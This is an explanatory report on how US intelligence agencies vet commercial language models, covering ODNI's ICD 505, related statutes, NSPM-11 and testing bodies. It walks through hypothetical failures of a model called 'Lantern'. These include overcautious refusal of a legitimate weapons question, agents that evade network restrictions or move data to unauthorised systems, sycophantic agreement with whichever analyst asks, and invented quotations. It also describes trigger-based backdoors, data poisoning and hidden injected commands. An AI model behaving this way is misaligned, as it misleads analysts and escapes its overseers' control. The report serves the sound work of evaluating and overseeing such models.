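# How US Intelligence Agencies Vet Commercial AI Models Before Using Them

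## What it means to vet a model for intelligence work

US intelligence agencies are bringing commercial language models onto their classified networks. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to produce text, and often computer code, in response to written instructions. Private companies build most frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models available at a given time, and sell them mainly to the public and ordinary businesses. An agency must decide whether a model is acceptable before its staff may use it. Vetting covers every assessment that informs this decision, whether of the model's security, performance and behaviour, the legality of using it, or the company that supplies it. Government documents often call the technical part TEVV, short for test, evaluation, verification and validation.

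Agencies want models for two broad purposes, analysis and operations. In analysis, a model finds, translates, summarises or weighs information, or drafts assessments for policymakers. In operations, it carries out or supports actions such as cyber operations and the collection of intelligence. The risks differ because a model that controls computer tools can do damage within minutes if it exceeds its instructions, but somebody will probably notice, whereas a source invented for an assessment may mislead a reader for much longer.

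### The bodies and what each decides

The intelligence community (IC) is the group of US agencies and offices that do intelligence work, and each member is called an "IC element". The Director of National Intelligence heads the IC, advises the president and oversees the National Intelligence Program, as Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* explains. Jay Clayton took the post on 3 August 2026. In October, he was also appointed to lead a White House group on AI, the "Super Intelligence Force", as KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) reports. He therefore heads the agencies that vet AI models and also coordinates the administration's effort to keep the United States ahead in building them.

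Clayton's staff, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), sets policy for the whole community. It has a chief AI officer, and the main rules on AI are in Intelligence Community Directive 505 (ICD 505). ODNI also contains the community's research arm, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which pays companies and universities to work on problems the agencies cannot yet solve. Agencies can learn from IARPA's findings what to test for, but each agency, such as the CIA, decides for itself which models to approve for use on its systems.

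The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects sensitive government networks. Its director is also the "National Manager" for the security of classified and military systems, according to *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a June 2026 guide by Horizon, which places technical experts in federal offices. An executive order from the same month, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, also made the director responsible for deciding whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The decision draws on a classified benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks that measures hacking ability.

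The NSA's AI Security Center works with companies to protect their models from theft and attack. Horizon also cites press reports that the center contributes expertise to a joint project of the NSA and Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, on how to safely deploy leading commercial models on the most highly classified systems. The project's sponsors announced it only internally, so outsiders know about it from the press.

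The Commerce Department also has a testing center, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), it is now called the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. According to the mission statement on its web page, its work includes making voluntary agreements with developers and running unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. The center also looks for backdoors and other covert behaviour in adversaries' systems, and it works with the intelligence community on methods and evaluations. The statement does not give it the power to approve or refuse a model for an intelligence agency.

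It is not settled how much of the government's testing CAISI will keep. The June order gives NIST only a consulting role, and Horizon describes a dispute in which OpenAI and others argued that a civilian agency, rather than the NSA, should evaluate frontier models.

### New official names since September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered executive agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in correspondence, reports, websites and policy documents (the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, 2026). The order's full text, in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, defines the new term as the technologies that federal law already covers under "artificial intelligence", so official documents about SI concern the same systems as before. Researchers usually reserve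 "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more able than any human, but the order's definition has no such threshold.

The two testing centers had changed their names by 20 October, when the NSA (2026) used both new names in a press release:

| Old name | New name |
|---|---|
| AI Security Center (NSA) | Super Intelligence Security Center |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (Commerce) | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, CAISSI |

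Agencies need not revise older documents, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, and statutes keep the old term unless Congress amends them. Some offices have relabelled older material anyway. The Intelligence Community now lists its 2020 AI ethics framework as the "Super Intelligence Ethics Framework", so readers may have to search for both terms.

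### From purchase to an analyst's desk

Suppose a company sells a model called Lantern, and an intelligence agency wants it for analysts who follow a foreign navy. After buying the model, the agency has to answer six questions before the analysts can use it. Real agencies may address them in a different order, or several at once.

Lawyers and contracting officers check whether the agency may lawfully acquire and use the model. They look at who owns the supplier, whether any statute bans the product, and how the agency may handle information about Americans. They also read the supplier's terms, which may forbid a use the agency has in mind. The Intelligence Community has guidance for this stage, *Interim Guidance for the IC Regarding the Acquisition and Use of Foundation SI Models*. A foundation model is a general-purpose model that can serve many applications.

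*Is the network safe with the model on it?* Ordinary customers send questions over the internet to the company's computers. Analysts cannot do that with secrets, so Lantern has to run on the "high side," the government networks that carry highly classified information. Engineers check who can log in, what the system records, how updates arrive and whether information can leak out. A responsible official then grants or refuses an authorization to operate, a formal decision that the system's security risk is acceptable on that network. This decision covers only security, so Lantern could be authorized even if it translates badly.

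*Has anyone tampered with the model?* A backdoor, or trojan, is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Lantern might summarise port reports correctly for months, yet leave out a class of submarine whenever a report contains a certain misspelled word. Data poisoning means corrupting the material that a model learns from or retrieves. A foreign service could publish hundreds of web pages giving a false range for a missile, which Lantern would repeat as fact. Poisoning is one way to plant a backdoor, but it can also distort answers without a trigger.

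Engineers can check for tampering by computing a short digital fingerprint of the file that holds Lantern's weights, the numerical parameters that fix its behaviour, and comparing it with the supplier's. A match is strong evidence that nobody altered the file on its way to the agency. The check can't detect poisoned training data, because the supplier would have taken the fingerprint after the data had already affected the weights. If Lantern is an open-weight model, anyone can download and examine the weights. Otherwise the agency can examine only what the supplier allows. Backdoors are hard to find among billions of numbers even with full access, and IARPA created its TrojAI program to work on detecting them.

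*Does it perform the task?* A high score on a public test does not show whether Lantern can translate naval slang or find the one relevant message in ten thousand. Evaluators need examples of the real work, with answers that experienced staff have checked, and a measure of how often people make the same mistakes. They also have to test the version analysts will use, with the same settings and connection to the agency's files.

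*Does it behave as instructed?* If Lantern has permission to search only one database, it should leave the others alone. It should also ignore commands that an outsider has hidden in a document it reads. Failures like these are more serious when a model works as an agent, taking a series of actions with software tools. The NSA calls it a "control incident" when agents take significant actions that the user did not intend and that have real-world effects. Its examples include getting around network restrictions, moving sensitive data to unauthorised systems, and exploiting a software flaw to gain access. Lantern may also be too cautious and refuse a legitimate question about a torpedo because its maker trained it to avoid talk of weapons.

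*Can analysts trust its written judgments?* The two faults that matter most here are sycophancy and fabrication. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. One analyst tells Lantern that she thinks a naval build-up is a bluff and asks whether the reports support her view. Lantern says they do. When her colleague, who expects an attack, asks about the same reports, Lantern says they support that view too. Fabrication, often called hallucination, is output that presents invented facts, quotations or sources as real. For example, Lantern might support a sentence about the fleet's fuel supply with an invented quotation from an admiral.

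A trial of reasonable size can miss rare faults. If Lantern invents a source in one summary out of every 200, and the errors are independent, a trial of 100 summaries has about a 61 per cent chance of containing no invented source. Evaluators would need about 600 summaries for a 95 per cent chance of getting at least one. Sycophancy requires a different test because no single answer reveals it. Evaluators have to ask the same question several times, changing only the opinion that the user expresses, and check whether the conclusion changes.

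The agency has to keep monitoring Lantern after it passes, because a new version from the supplier may behave differently on any of these points. The earlier results would then apply to a model the analysts no longer use.

### Data integrity and analytic integrity

Officials use "integrity" for two different properties. Data integrity, a security property, means that nobody has altered the data or the model without authorisation. Analytic integrity means that the finished analysis is accurate, properly sourced, explicit about uncertainty and not slanted towards what the reader wants. The intelligence community's standards for analysis are in another directive, ICD 203.

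Lantern can pass every check of data integrity and still fail on analytic integrity. Its file may match the supplier's fingerprint, the agency's reports may be unaltered, and the logs may show no intruder. But when an analyst asks for an assessment, Lantern could still write that an attack is "very likely" based on one doubtful informant, and omit a report that points the other way. A security team would not find this fault by inspecting the system, because the only way to find it is to compare the assessment with the reports.

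The opposite failure is also possible. If an adversary has slipped a false report into the database, Lantern may cite it correctly, describe its uncertainty fairly, and reason soundly to a wrong conclusion. So an agency needs both kinds of check, and people with different skills to carry them out.

Researchers at ODNI have worried both about security and about models making things up. In January 2024, The Japan Times described BENGAL, an IARPA project on the faults of language models, as part of an effort to use the technology without opening up access to the nation's secrets or generating false data. Tim McKinnon, the data scientist who runs the project, told the paper that "there are a lot of unknowns".

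### Testing for danger and testing for fitness

Much of the government testing that reaches the news examines what harm a criminal, a terrorist or a hostile state could do with a model. An agency choosing a tool for its analysts also has to judge whether the model is fit for use. An ability that raises concern in a test for danger can make a model more useful to the agency. For example, a model that can find flaws in software would alarm an official thinking about criminals but appeal to one who runs cyber operations.

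The version tested also often differs from the one an agency will install. NIST's May 2026 statement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*, reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations and that companies frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards. Testing these models makes sense when the aim is to learn the most a model could do in the wrong hands. The results are weaker evidence about the installed product, because its safeguards may change what it answers and what it refuses.

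In November 2026 CAISSI sought comments on NIST's draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is the extra ability a person gains from having the model. In research on dangerous uses, the term usually means help with something like a weapon or a cyberattack. An analyst's tool should also provide uplift, but an agency would want to measure it by the quality of the analyst's assessments.

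Some of the centre's work is more relevant to fitness. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) mentions a partnership on approaches to evaluating AI systems with the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government. NIST also runs a consortium of outside organisations, and ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members* describes a group within it that works with IARPA on misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, flawed reasoning and vulnerabilities. The group's stated purpose is to support the use of language models in intelligence analysis. Both efforts are meant to develop methods, and neither certifies any particular model. When a company or an official announces that "the government" has tested a model, it is worth asking which of the two questions the test addressed.

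### What outsiders can see

Statutes, executive orders and unclassified directives are public, and they set out who must do what, but they do not show whether anyone has done it. Research programs often publish their methods and results, though usually for experimental or older models, and a press release may confirm that a test happened without giving a score. Officials sometimes speak on the record, as McKinnon did. Beyond that, much of what outsiders know about particular models on particular networks comes from journalists with unnamed sources and from suppliers, who have a commercial reason to advertise an approval.

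Agencies can classify the test questions, the results, the pass mark and the names of the models. Some of this secrecy is justified, because test questions drawn from real work would show an adversary which subjects an agency follows and what it has collected, and a list of a model's failures would show how to exploit it. But the secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether the vetting is good enough. For example, the existence of the benchmark for hacking ability under the June order is public, but its contents are classified. For faults of analysis, even the existence of a test can be secret, so the public record could look the same whether an agency had tested its models thoroughly for sycophancy or had never tried.

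## The intelligence community's AI directive and the law behind it

Avril Haines signed ICD 505, the intelligence community's main directive on AI, on 17 January 2025, in her last days as Director of National Intelligence. Eight months earlier, The Washington Times (2024) had reported that ODNI was preparing its first directive on AI, with minimum standards for all 18 agencies. A statute, 50 U.S.C. 3334m, had already required ODNI to write AI policies. Congress passed it in December 2022 and added to it in December 2023 and December 2025.

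ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is the amended text of the directive. The amendments, which ODNI calls technical, followed President Trump's orders of 20 January 2025 against federal diversity programmes. The earlier version, ODNI's *ICD 505*, listed the intelligence community's diversity chief among the officials to consult about unintended bias in AI, but the amended version omits that post.

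ICD 505 gives agencies a series of duties that begin when someone proposes to use a model and end when the agency retires it. It does not set a single test that a model must pass.

### Approval for each use

An agency must have a process for evaluating proposals to accept an AI system "for use or reuse" and for making sure that the system suits the proposed use. Suppose an agency approves Lantern, the hypothetical model for naval analysts, to translate intercepted messages. If a branch chief later wants to use it to draft assessments, the agency has to consider that use too, because skill at translation is poor evidence that a model can weigh conflicting reports.

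ODNI left the design of this process to the agencies. The directive doesn't list tests, set a minimum score or specify who makes the decision. Katie Noyes, the FBI's chief AI officer, explained in ExecutiveGov's *Maj. Gen. Robert Kinney on DIA's AI Sprint, MCP Adoption* that the bureau, which is part of the intelligence community, has 139 AI use cases and an internal AI Review Board that assesses their risks case by case. Her account doesn't describe the board's tests or include the number of proposals it has refused.

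Every agency must have a chief AI officer like Noyes, who oversees its AI and sits on a council led by the intelligence community's chief AI officer. Officials deciding on an authorization to operate must consult the agency's chief AI officer when compliance with the directive requires it. The agency must also assess the system's impact, following guidance from ODNI's civil liberties and privacy officer.

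The agency must then enter the model in a central registry that staff across the community can search. An agency considering Lantern could look up who already uses it, unless the entry is too sensitive to share. A separate registry may hold such entries. The community's chief AI officer decides what an entry contains, and the directive does not require it to include test results. Outsiders do not know whether the registry is working or how many models it lists.

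### Checks after approval

Agencies must keep testing their AI for "unexpected performance shifts", either continuously or at intervals they choose. Performance could shift after the supplier updates the model or after a change in the material that analysts feed into it. Suppose Lantern correctly translates 95 of 100 sampled messages in January and 88 of another 100 in June. That drop could be due to chance, but a drop from 95% to 88% in samples of 1,000 would almost certainly be real. ICD 505 doesn't specify how large the samples should be or how large a drop should lead the agency to stop using the model.

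Agencies must also audit their AI periodically, including the hardware, software and data, and their staff must be able to review and verify the results. The directive doesn't set an interval for these audits. It also doesn't require an outside auditor, so an agency that wants Lantern to succeed could be the only body evaluating it.

Each agency needs a way to respond when a model gives "unexpected, inaccurate, or unintentionally biased" outputs, and it must tell users how to report problems. This provision comes closest to addressing fabrication, since an invented source is an inaccurate output. However, it works only if somebody notices the fault. A user may well notice a quotation that she can't find in the original report, but she is less likely to complain that Lantern agreed with her.

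When an agency expects a change to its AI that could seriously disrupt another agency's work, it must notify the community's chief AI officer at least 30 days in advance. If the change is unexpected, it must give notice as soon as it can. The distinction matters for commercial models because the supplier, rather than the agency, may decide when a version changes.

### Waivers

ICD 505 also provides for a risk management framework with minimum practices for the whole community. ODNI took its baseline from President Biden's October 2024 National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) and the memorandum's companion framework. An agency may waive a minimum practice, but it must normally report the waiver to the community's chief AI officer within three days of issuing or renewing it. That officer passes it to the civil liberties and privacy officer.

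An agency has three days after deciding to waive a practice to report the waiver, so it can be using the model without that practice before anyone at ODNI knows. The directive does not require ODNI's consent for a waiver. Prompt reporting still lets the chief AI officer notice if several agencies are skipping the same practice. Agencies must keep an inventory of their waivers but do not have to publish it, and the number of waivers is not publicly known.

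### Could the model reveal secrets?

A model that has processed classified data may later repeat it to someone who should not see it. The agency's chief AI officer must therefore decide whether each system has a "reasonable potential to reveal or recreate" the classified data that authorised staff have exposed it to.

If the answer is yes, the system's outputs take the highest classification and the most restrictive markings of everything it has been exposed to. For example, if engineers trained Lantern further on a collection of secret reports and one top-secret report, even its translation of a newspaper article would be top secret by default. Staff may mark a particular output differently if the classification rules support it. If the answer is no, staff classify an output as they would if a person had written it. Either way, the model must run on computers approved for the data it handles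 and the data it could reveal.

The answer depends partly on how the agency has connected the model to its data. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model on further material, changes the model's weights, which may then preserve passages from that material. *The Collection Fallacy*, Feldman's 2026 article in the *Journal of National Security Law & Policy*, reviews research that found models are most prone to repeat passages that occur often or have an unusual form. If the agency instead lets the model search a database while it answers, the weights stay the same, but the model can still disclose what it finds.

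Evaluators could test for memorised text by giving Lantern the opening words of a secret report and checking whether it continues with the real text. If it doesn't, that is some evidence of safety, but a different prompt might succeed. The directive leaves the method to best practices that the community's chief AI officer is supposed to develop. This test checks for leaked secrets, not accuracy, so a model that invents reports might pass.

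### Limits of the directive

ICD 505 does not apply when an agency tests a vendor or product "for the purpose of making a procurement or acquisition decision", provided the agency does not otherwise use the product in its operations. The exemption is practical, since an agency can try five models without registering and auditing all of them, but it also removes the directive's requirements when the agency can most easily reject a product. If Lantern invents sources during a trial and the agency buys it anyway, the directive does not require the buyers to report that result to the people who later approve its uses.

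A second exemption covers AI that is free to the public, if the agency has not modified it and uses it on the same terms as everyone else. Only the risk management framework still applies. This exemption could cover an analyst who asks a free chatbot an unclassified question.

ICD 505's most important limit for analysis is in its passage on bias, which prohibits unlawful discriminatory bias in the community's AI but refers readers to ICD 203, the directive on analytic standards, for analytic bias. A later passage requires that, "when relevant", AI "be designed and deployed to enable IC personnel to adhere to analytic standards", including ICD 203 and the sourcing rules in ICD 206.

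This duty is limited. The directive does not specify when the standards are relevant or who decides. The model's output does not have to meet the standards if staff can still meet them. Lantern might comply by linking each sentence of a summary to a report, even if some sentences misrepresent the reports, because an analyst could follow the links and correct the errors. An agency that buys a finished commercial model also has little influence over how the supplier designed it, and can mainly control deployment, such as the instructions and the interface.

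Much of the responsibility therefore falls on the analyst. Staff remain accountable for analysis that uses AI, and they must be able to "review, challenge, and reject or replace" the AI's findings when appropriate. Agencies must also tell recipients, for instance with a watermark, when AI produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, unless secrecy prevents it. There is a good case for this arrangement, because analysts cannot blame the software for a wrong assessment. But it is a poor defence against sycophancy, since people rarely challenge a conclusion they already hold. ICD 505 neither names sycophancy or fabrication nor requires a test for either.

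### What Congress required in 2023

The statute is more specific than the directive about how to evaluate a model. PolicyRisk's *Additional Responsibilities of Director of National Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Policies* reproduces 50 U.S.C. 3334m, with its notes, from the official US Code. In December 2023 Congress gave the Director of National Intelligence one year to establish a list of policies and required an annual review of each. Haines signed ICD 505 twenty-six days after the deadline.

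The directive covers only part of the list:

| What Congress required in 2023 | Closest provision in ICD 505 |
|---|---|
| Conditions for monitoring performance, and for retraining or retiring a model | Continuous or periodic tests, with no conditions for retraining or retirement |
| Written performance objectives, and a way to enforce them in contracts | No rule on enforcement in contracts |
| How to audit models and which documents auditors should receive | Periodic audits, with no list of documents |
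| When to test for attacks on availability, integrity or privacy | Approval before staff attack their own AI, with no rule on when they should |
| Guidelines for tracking the effects of retraining or retirement on connected systems | Notice of changes that could harm another agency's work |
| Standards for documenting synthetic and altered training data | The community's chief data officer must write them |

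The gaps in the table do not prove that ODNI failed to comply. The directive lets the intelligence community's chief AI officer issue further standards and guidance. These could contain the missing rules, and ODNI does not have to publish them.

The duty on attacks covers three kinds of harm. An attack on availability stops a model from working, for example by flooding Lantern with requests until analysts can't use it. An attack on integrity changes the model's behaviour without permission, perhaps through an instruction hidden in a document. An attack on privacy extracts information that the model should protect, such as names from its training data. Testers look for these weaknesses by trying what an adversary would try. Such tests would not show whether Lantern flatters its users when nobody is attacking it.

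### The additions of December 2025

Congress returned to the subject in the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), Public Law 119-60. Division F, the intelligence authorization act for the year, ordered the removal of the Chinese application DeepSeek from intelligence systems and made several changes to the vetting of models in general.

Congress extended ODNI's policies, "to the greatest extent possible", to models that are generally available to the public and that agencies host in classified environments, a description that fits commercial language models quite closely. The community's chief AI officer, or another officer the director chooses, must now establish standards for testing models "in proportion to risk". The standards must include benchmarks and methods for performance, efficacy, safety, fairness, transparency, accountability, appropriateness, lawfulness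 and trustworthiness. PolicyRisk's text has no deadline for this work, whereas the 2023 limit was one year.

The chief AI officer must also set standards for secure computing environments in which agencies can test models before acquiring them. Agencies could then try Lantern on real classified material before paying for it, without exposing that material to the supplier. The provision partly fills the gap left by ICD 505's exemption for purchase testing, but Congress did not require every agency to test every model in these environments before buying it.

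After acquisition, each agency's head must "track and evaluate performance" of its AI, judging it by efficacy and seven other qualities on the list. Congress also told ODNI to identify, by 18 December 2026, the AI systems and functions that other agencies could most easily reuse. Reuse saves money, but a second agency may have different documents and questions, so the first agency's test results may not apply.

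#### The three named uses

The testing standards must cover models "across common use cases, including machine translation, object detection, and object recognition". Object detection locates things in an image, and object recognition identifies them. These examples seem somewhat dated now that language models can draft whole assessments.

All three tasks are fairly easy to score because evaluators can prepare answers in advance. Suppose an aerial photograph contains 40 aircraft, and a program marks 38 objects as aircraft, of which 34 are. The program has found 85 per cent of the aircraft (its recall), and about 89 per cent of its marks are correct (its precision). Translation is harder to score exactly because a sentence can have several good translations, but a fluent reader can compare the result with the original and see whether the model has omitted or added a warning.

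Preparing a correct answer to "Will the fleet attack?" is much harder. Competent analysts may disagree, and a well-argued assessment can still turn out to be wrong. Evaluators instead have to check whether the claims match the sources and whether the stated confidence fits the evidence. A benchmark limited to the three named tasks could detect some fabrication, such as a sentence added in translation, but it would probably miss sycophancy, because none of the tasks requires the model to respond to a user's opinion.

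The list does not prevent ODNI from going further, because "including" in legal drafting normally introduces examples without excluding others. The words "common use cases" even suggest that ODNI should. Feldman cites press reports that analysts increasingly use language models to process raw intelligence and draft analytic products, and if drafting has become common, standards that left it out would fit the wording badly. "Trustworthiness" and "efficacy" are also broad enough to cover an invented quotation. The examples suggest which uses legislators had in mind, but they can't show what ODNI's testers measure.

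### Vendors and viewpoints

Officials could use testing standards to put political pressure on suppliers, for example by declaring a model untrustworthy until the company makes it more favourable to the government's position on some dispute. To prevent this, Congress added a rule stating that nothing in the new provisions authorises intelligence staff to make a current or potential supplier change its model to "favor a particular viewpoint".

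The rule governs only how to interpret the provisions on publicly available models and testing standards, so an official cannot cite them as authority for such an order. It does not stop an agency from measuring a model's slant or refusing to buy a model because of it. Asking a supplier to reduce sycophancy also seems compatible with the rule, since the aim is to stop the model from favouring whichever view the user holds.

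Other requests would be harder to classify. Suppose Lantern repeats a foreign government's claim to a disputed island as fact, and an agency asks the supplier to correct it. The agency would call this a matter of accuracy, but the supplier could reply that the new answer favours the American position. The rule does not define "viewpoint" in a way that would settle the argument.

### The 2024 guidance on foundation models

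Before an agency tests how well a model works, its lawyers have to decide how the rules on Americans' data apply to buying it. Executive Order 12333, issued in 1981, lets intelligence agencies collect, keep and share information about "US persons", mainly citizens and permanent residents, only under procedures that the attorney general has approved. Those procedures were written with documents and databases in mind. A commercial language model is trained on vast amounts of text about Americans, so an agency that bought one might seem to have collected all of that text.

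In October 2024, government lawyers concluded that acquiring a model does not by itself generally count as collecting its training data. It may count if the agency can access the original data, has the authority to do so and intends to. Their conclusions appear in the *Common Intelligence Community Interim Guidance Regarding the Acquisition and Use of Foundation AI Models* (2024), available as an unofficial copy in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents. Under this guidance, agencies should examine the purpose, the intended use and, where practicable, the developer's training data before acquiring a model. They should proceed only if the acquisition is lawful and the model's value outweighs the risks that they cannot reduce.

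The rules become stricter once the agency adds its own information. If it uses information about Americans to fine-tune a model, or connects the model to a database of such information, the attorney general's procedures apply. Prompting a model can also count as collecting information. Suppose an analyst asks Lantern for an American shipping executive's home town, which her agency does not have on file. If she saves or uses the answer, the agency should presume it has collected information about him. The guidance has no separate rule for answers Lantern has made up, and no test of accuracy.

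Feldman, a law student at Yale, accepts the lawyers' approach to buying models but criticises their approach to fine-tuning. He argues that database rules make no sense for a model's weights. The Defense Department's procedures limit how long an agency may keep unevaluated information about Americans, generally to five years. An agency can delete a document from a database, but it cannot reliably remove that document's influence from a fine-tuned model without retraining it. The rules on sharing and searching create similar problems, since an agency cannot share just part of a model, and a prompt does not look up a stored record.

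Feldman predicts that cautious agencies will give up on adapting models and rely on commercial ones they cannot properly inspect. If he is right, rules that protect privacy would also make vetting harder, because engineers would have less access to the weights and training data where tampering might show. The technical part of his case is strong, but the prediction is less certain. He bases it on the wording of the rules, and he acknowledges that the phrase "where applicable" might give agencies some freedom, although he doubts their lawyers would rely on it. Agencies can also fine-tune models on material that contains no information about Americans. Scale AI's Defense Llama, Feldman's example of fine-tuning for classified networks, was fine-tuned on military doctrine, humanitarian law and intelligence guides.

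The lawyers promised to review the guidance every six months. When Feldman wrote in 2026, the government had not publicly issued a revision.

### What ODNI has issued since

On 26 March 2026, ODNI said it "is developing" the policy framework, governance and standards needed to speed up the adoption of AI "for cybersecurity and other critical technology". This was the last item in ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Announces Largest-Ever Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Investment and Modernization Effort* (2026), in which Tulsi Gabbard, then the director, reported on a year of changes to the community's computer systems. Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies’ AI adoption* (2026), which drew partly on an unnamed ODNI official, also described the framework as unfinished. Neither account mentions standards for testing the quality of analysis, and ODNI has not publicly released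 a finished version of the framework.

By then ODNI had launched a shared repository of cybersecurity authorizations so that agencies would not have to repeat each other's assessments of the same hardware and software. If one agency has authorized Lantern, another could use the repository to save months of security work.

ICD 505 was still on ODNI's official list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, at the end of July 2026, and no revision beyond the technical amendments is publicly known. In June, however, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance", so the directive's minimum practices for managing risk now refer to a memorandum that is no longer in force. The agencies have orders to update their policies once new guidance arrives.

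Congress may also change who does the work. In May 2026, the Senate Intelligence Committee proposed abolishing the post of community chief data officer in its *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Under ICD 505, that officer sets the standards for documenting training data, so someone else would have to take that over. The committee recommended the bill for passage in August, in its *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The House committee approved a bill in July that would establish a chief AI officer for the community, according to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026). ICD 505 already provides for such an officer, but ODNI can amend a directive without asking Congress.

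At least three people have led ODNI since January 2025: Haines, Gabbard and Jay Clayton. Clayton also has a White House job that includes leading discussions of domestic technology and economic policy, according to *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026). ODNI's staffing and budget for work on testing standards are not public. The Senate bill would authorise $568 million for the director's management account, plus classified amounts, but that total does not show how much would go to AI testing.

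The Senate Intelligence Committee would also require ODNI to report every six months on new uses of AI that agencies are considering. For each use, ODNI would have to list the tests already done and those still needed, and state whether the intelligence community has the resources to carry them out. The reports would be classified.

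## The 2026 presidential memorandum on AI in national security

President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) on 5 June 2026. It rescinded President Biden's October 2024 memorandum, NSM-25, along with a public list of steps that agencies had to complete before using AI for high-risk purposes. Trump replaced them with four general principles and gave officials 90 or 120 days to write most of the detailed rules. Both deadlines have passed, but no published version of the main testing rules had been found by early December 2026.

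### What the 2024 rules required

The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as NSM-25, made agencies responsible for evaluating the AI they wanted to use for national security work. It expressly excluded the Commerce Department's testing center, then called the AI Safety Institute, from that role. Biden also told the Defense Department and the intelligence community to revise their policies to account for "inaccurate outputs" and "threats to analytic integrity when employing AI tools", but he did not prescribe a test for either problem.

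A companion document, the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security*, set out the detailed steps. They were mandatory for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision or action that could create or worsen significant risks to national security, rights or safety. Officials had to presume that certain uses were high-impact, including using AI as the "sole means of producing and disseminating finished intelligence analysis".

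Suppose an agency wanted Lantern to write a daily bulletin on foreign ports and send it out without anyone reviewing it. Before starting, the agency would have had to:

- write a risk assessment that covered the ways Lantern could fail, compared it with other ways of doing the job and weighed its benefits against the remaining risks;
- assess the data behind the model, relying on the supplier's description if it could not see the training data, and record how it would measure and limit errors;
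- test Lantern in a realistic setting, and give up the plan if the model did not perform as intended;
- obtain, where practicable, an evaluation from someone with no direct part in developing the system;
- look for unlawful discrimination and harmful bias;
- train the operators in how Lantern tends to fail, and guard against automation bias, people's habit of accepting a machine's answer too readily.

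The agency would also have had to warn readers that the bulletin was based solely on AI outputs. A realistic test that measured errors would probably have revealed frequent fabrication. However, the independent reviewer could be the agency's own chief AI officer, so the framework did not guarantee outside scrutiny.

If an analyst edited Lantern's draft before it went out, AI was no longer the sole producer and the presumption did not apply. The general definition might still have covered the draft if an important decision was based mainly on it, but the agency itself decided whether that was the case. For uses that were not high-impact, the framework only encouraged agencies to follow the same steps, so much everyday summarising and drafting could have gone ahead without them.

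A chief AI officer could waive a step for up to a year at a time, for example if it would unacceptably impede critical operations. The Director of National Intelligence had to publish the intelligence community's total number of waivers each year. Agencies had 180 days to start following the steps, so the steps were compulsory for little more than a year before Trump rescinded them. The number of uses agencies tested or rejected in that time is not publicly known.

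### Adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability

NSPM-11 groups the new policy under four "pillars". The first, adoption, requires agencies to remove unnecessary barriers and make the most advanced frontier models broadly available to their staff "without delay". Under the second, adaptation, agencies should normally use commercial or open-source products from a range of suppliers, make sure they suit the intended use, and customise or build their own only where security or the mission rules out a commercial product.

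Most of the memorandum's material on vetting is under assurance. The White House wants AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and it requires "rigorous" testing, evaluation, validation and verification. Agencies must also ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable a system they depend on or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. That rule would help keep an agency's test results valid after purchase.

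The fourth pillar, accountability, makes commanders and agency heads responsible for using AI lawfully. It prohibits national security agencies from developing or using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or carry out unlawful surveillance.

Small Wars Journal (2026) highlighted that Trump kept parts of NSM-25, including the language on human accountability and civil liberties, but dropped the requirements for several layers of review before deployment. He also dropped the phrases "inaccurate outputs" and "analytic integrity". The new policy may still cover these concerns, depending on how officials interpret its more general terms.

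### Would a sycophantic or fabricating model fail?

The White House defined five properties that matter for testing. One is AI security, which means protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of a system. Integrity here means data integrity. Lantern could invent quotations and flatter every analyst without failing on any of these, because nobody has stolen, altered or blocked anything.

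Reliability is the ability "to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions", so the result depends on what the agency requires. If every quotation must appear in the cited report, one invented quotation is a failure. If Lantern only has to summarise a report in under 300 words within a minute, it can pass while inventing things. An agency could also require Lantern to reach the same conclusion whichever view the analyst expresses, which a sycophantic model would fail to do. This definition offers the best chance of catching both invention and sycophancy, but only if the agency writes requirements that cover them.

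A robust system maintains "a level of performance" in varied circumstances, including some that its designers did not intend. Suppose Lantern answers 90 of 100 questions correctly when analysts ask them neutrally, but only 60 when they first state a mistaken opinion. Evaluators who varied the user's stated opinion would find that Lantern is not robust. Fabrication is harder to catch this way, because a model that invents a source in one of every 200 summaries, whatever the conditions, maintains its level of performance.

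Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives. A careless test could reward sycophancy, because a model that adopts whatever view the user holds looks easy to steer. A better test would give Lantern the objective of contradicting analysts when the reports contradict them, and check whether it does. Inventing sources would count against Lantern's steerability if it continued after engineers had tried to train or instruct it to stop.

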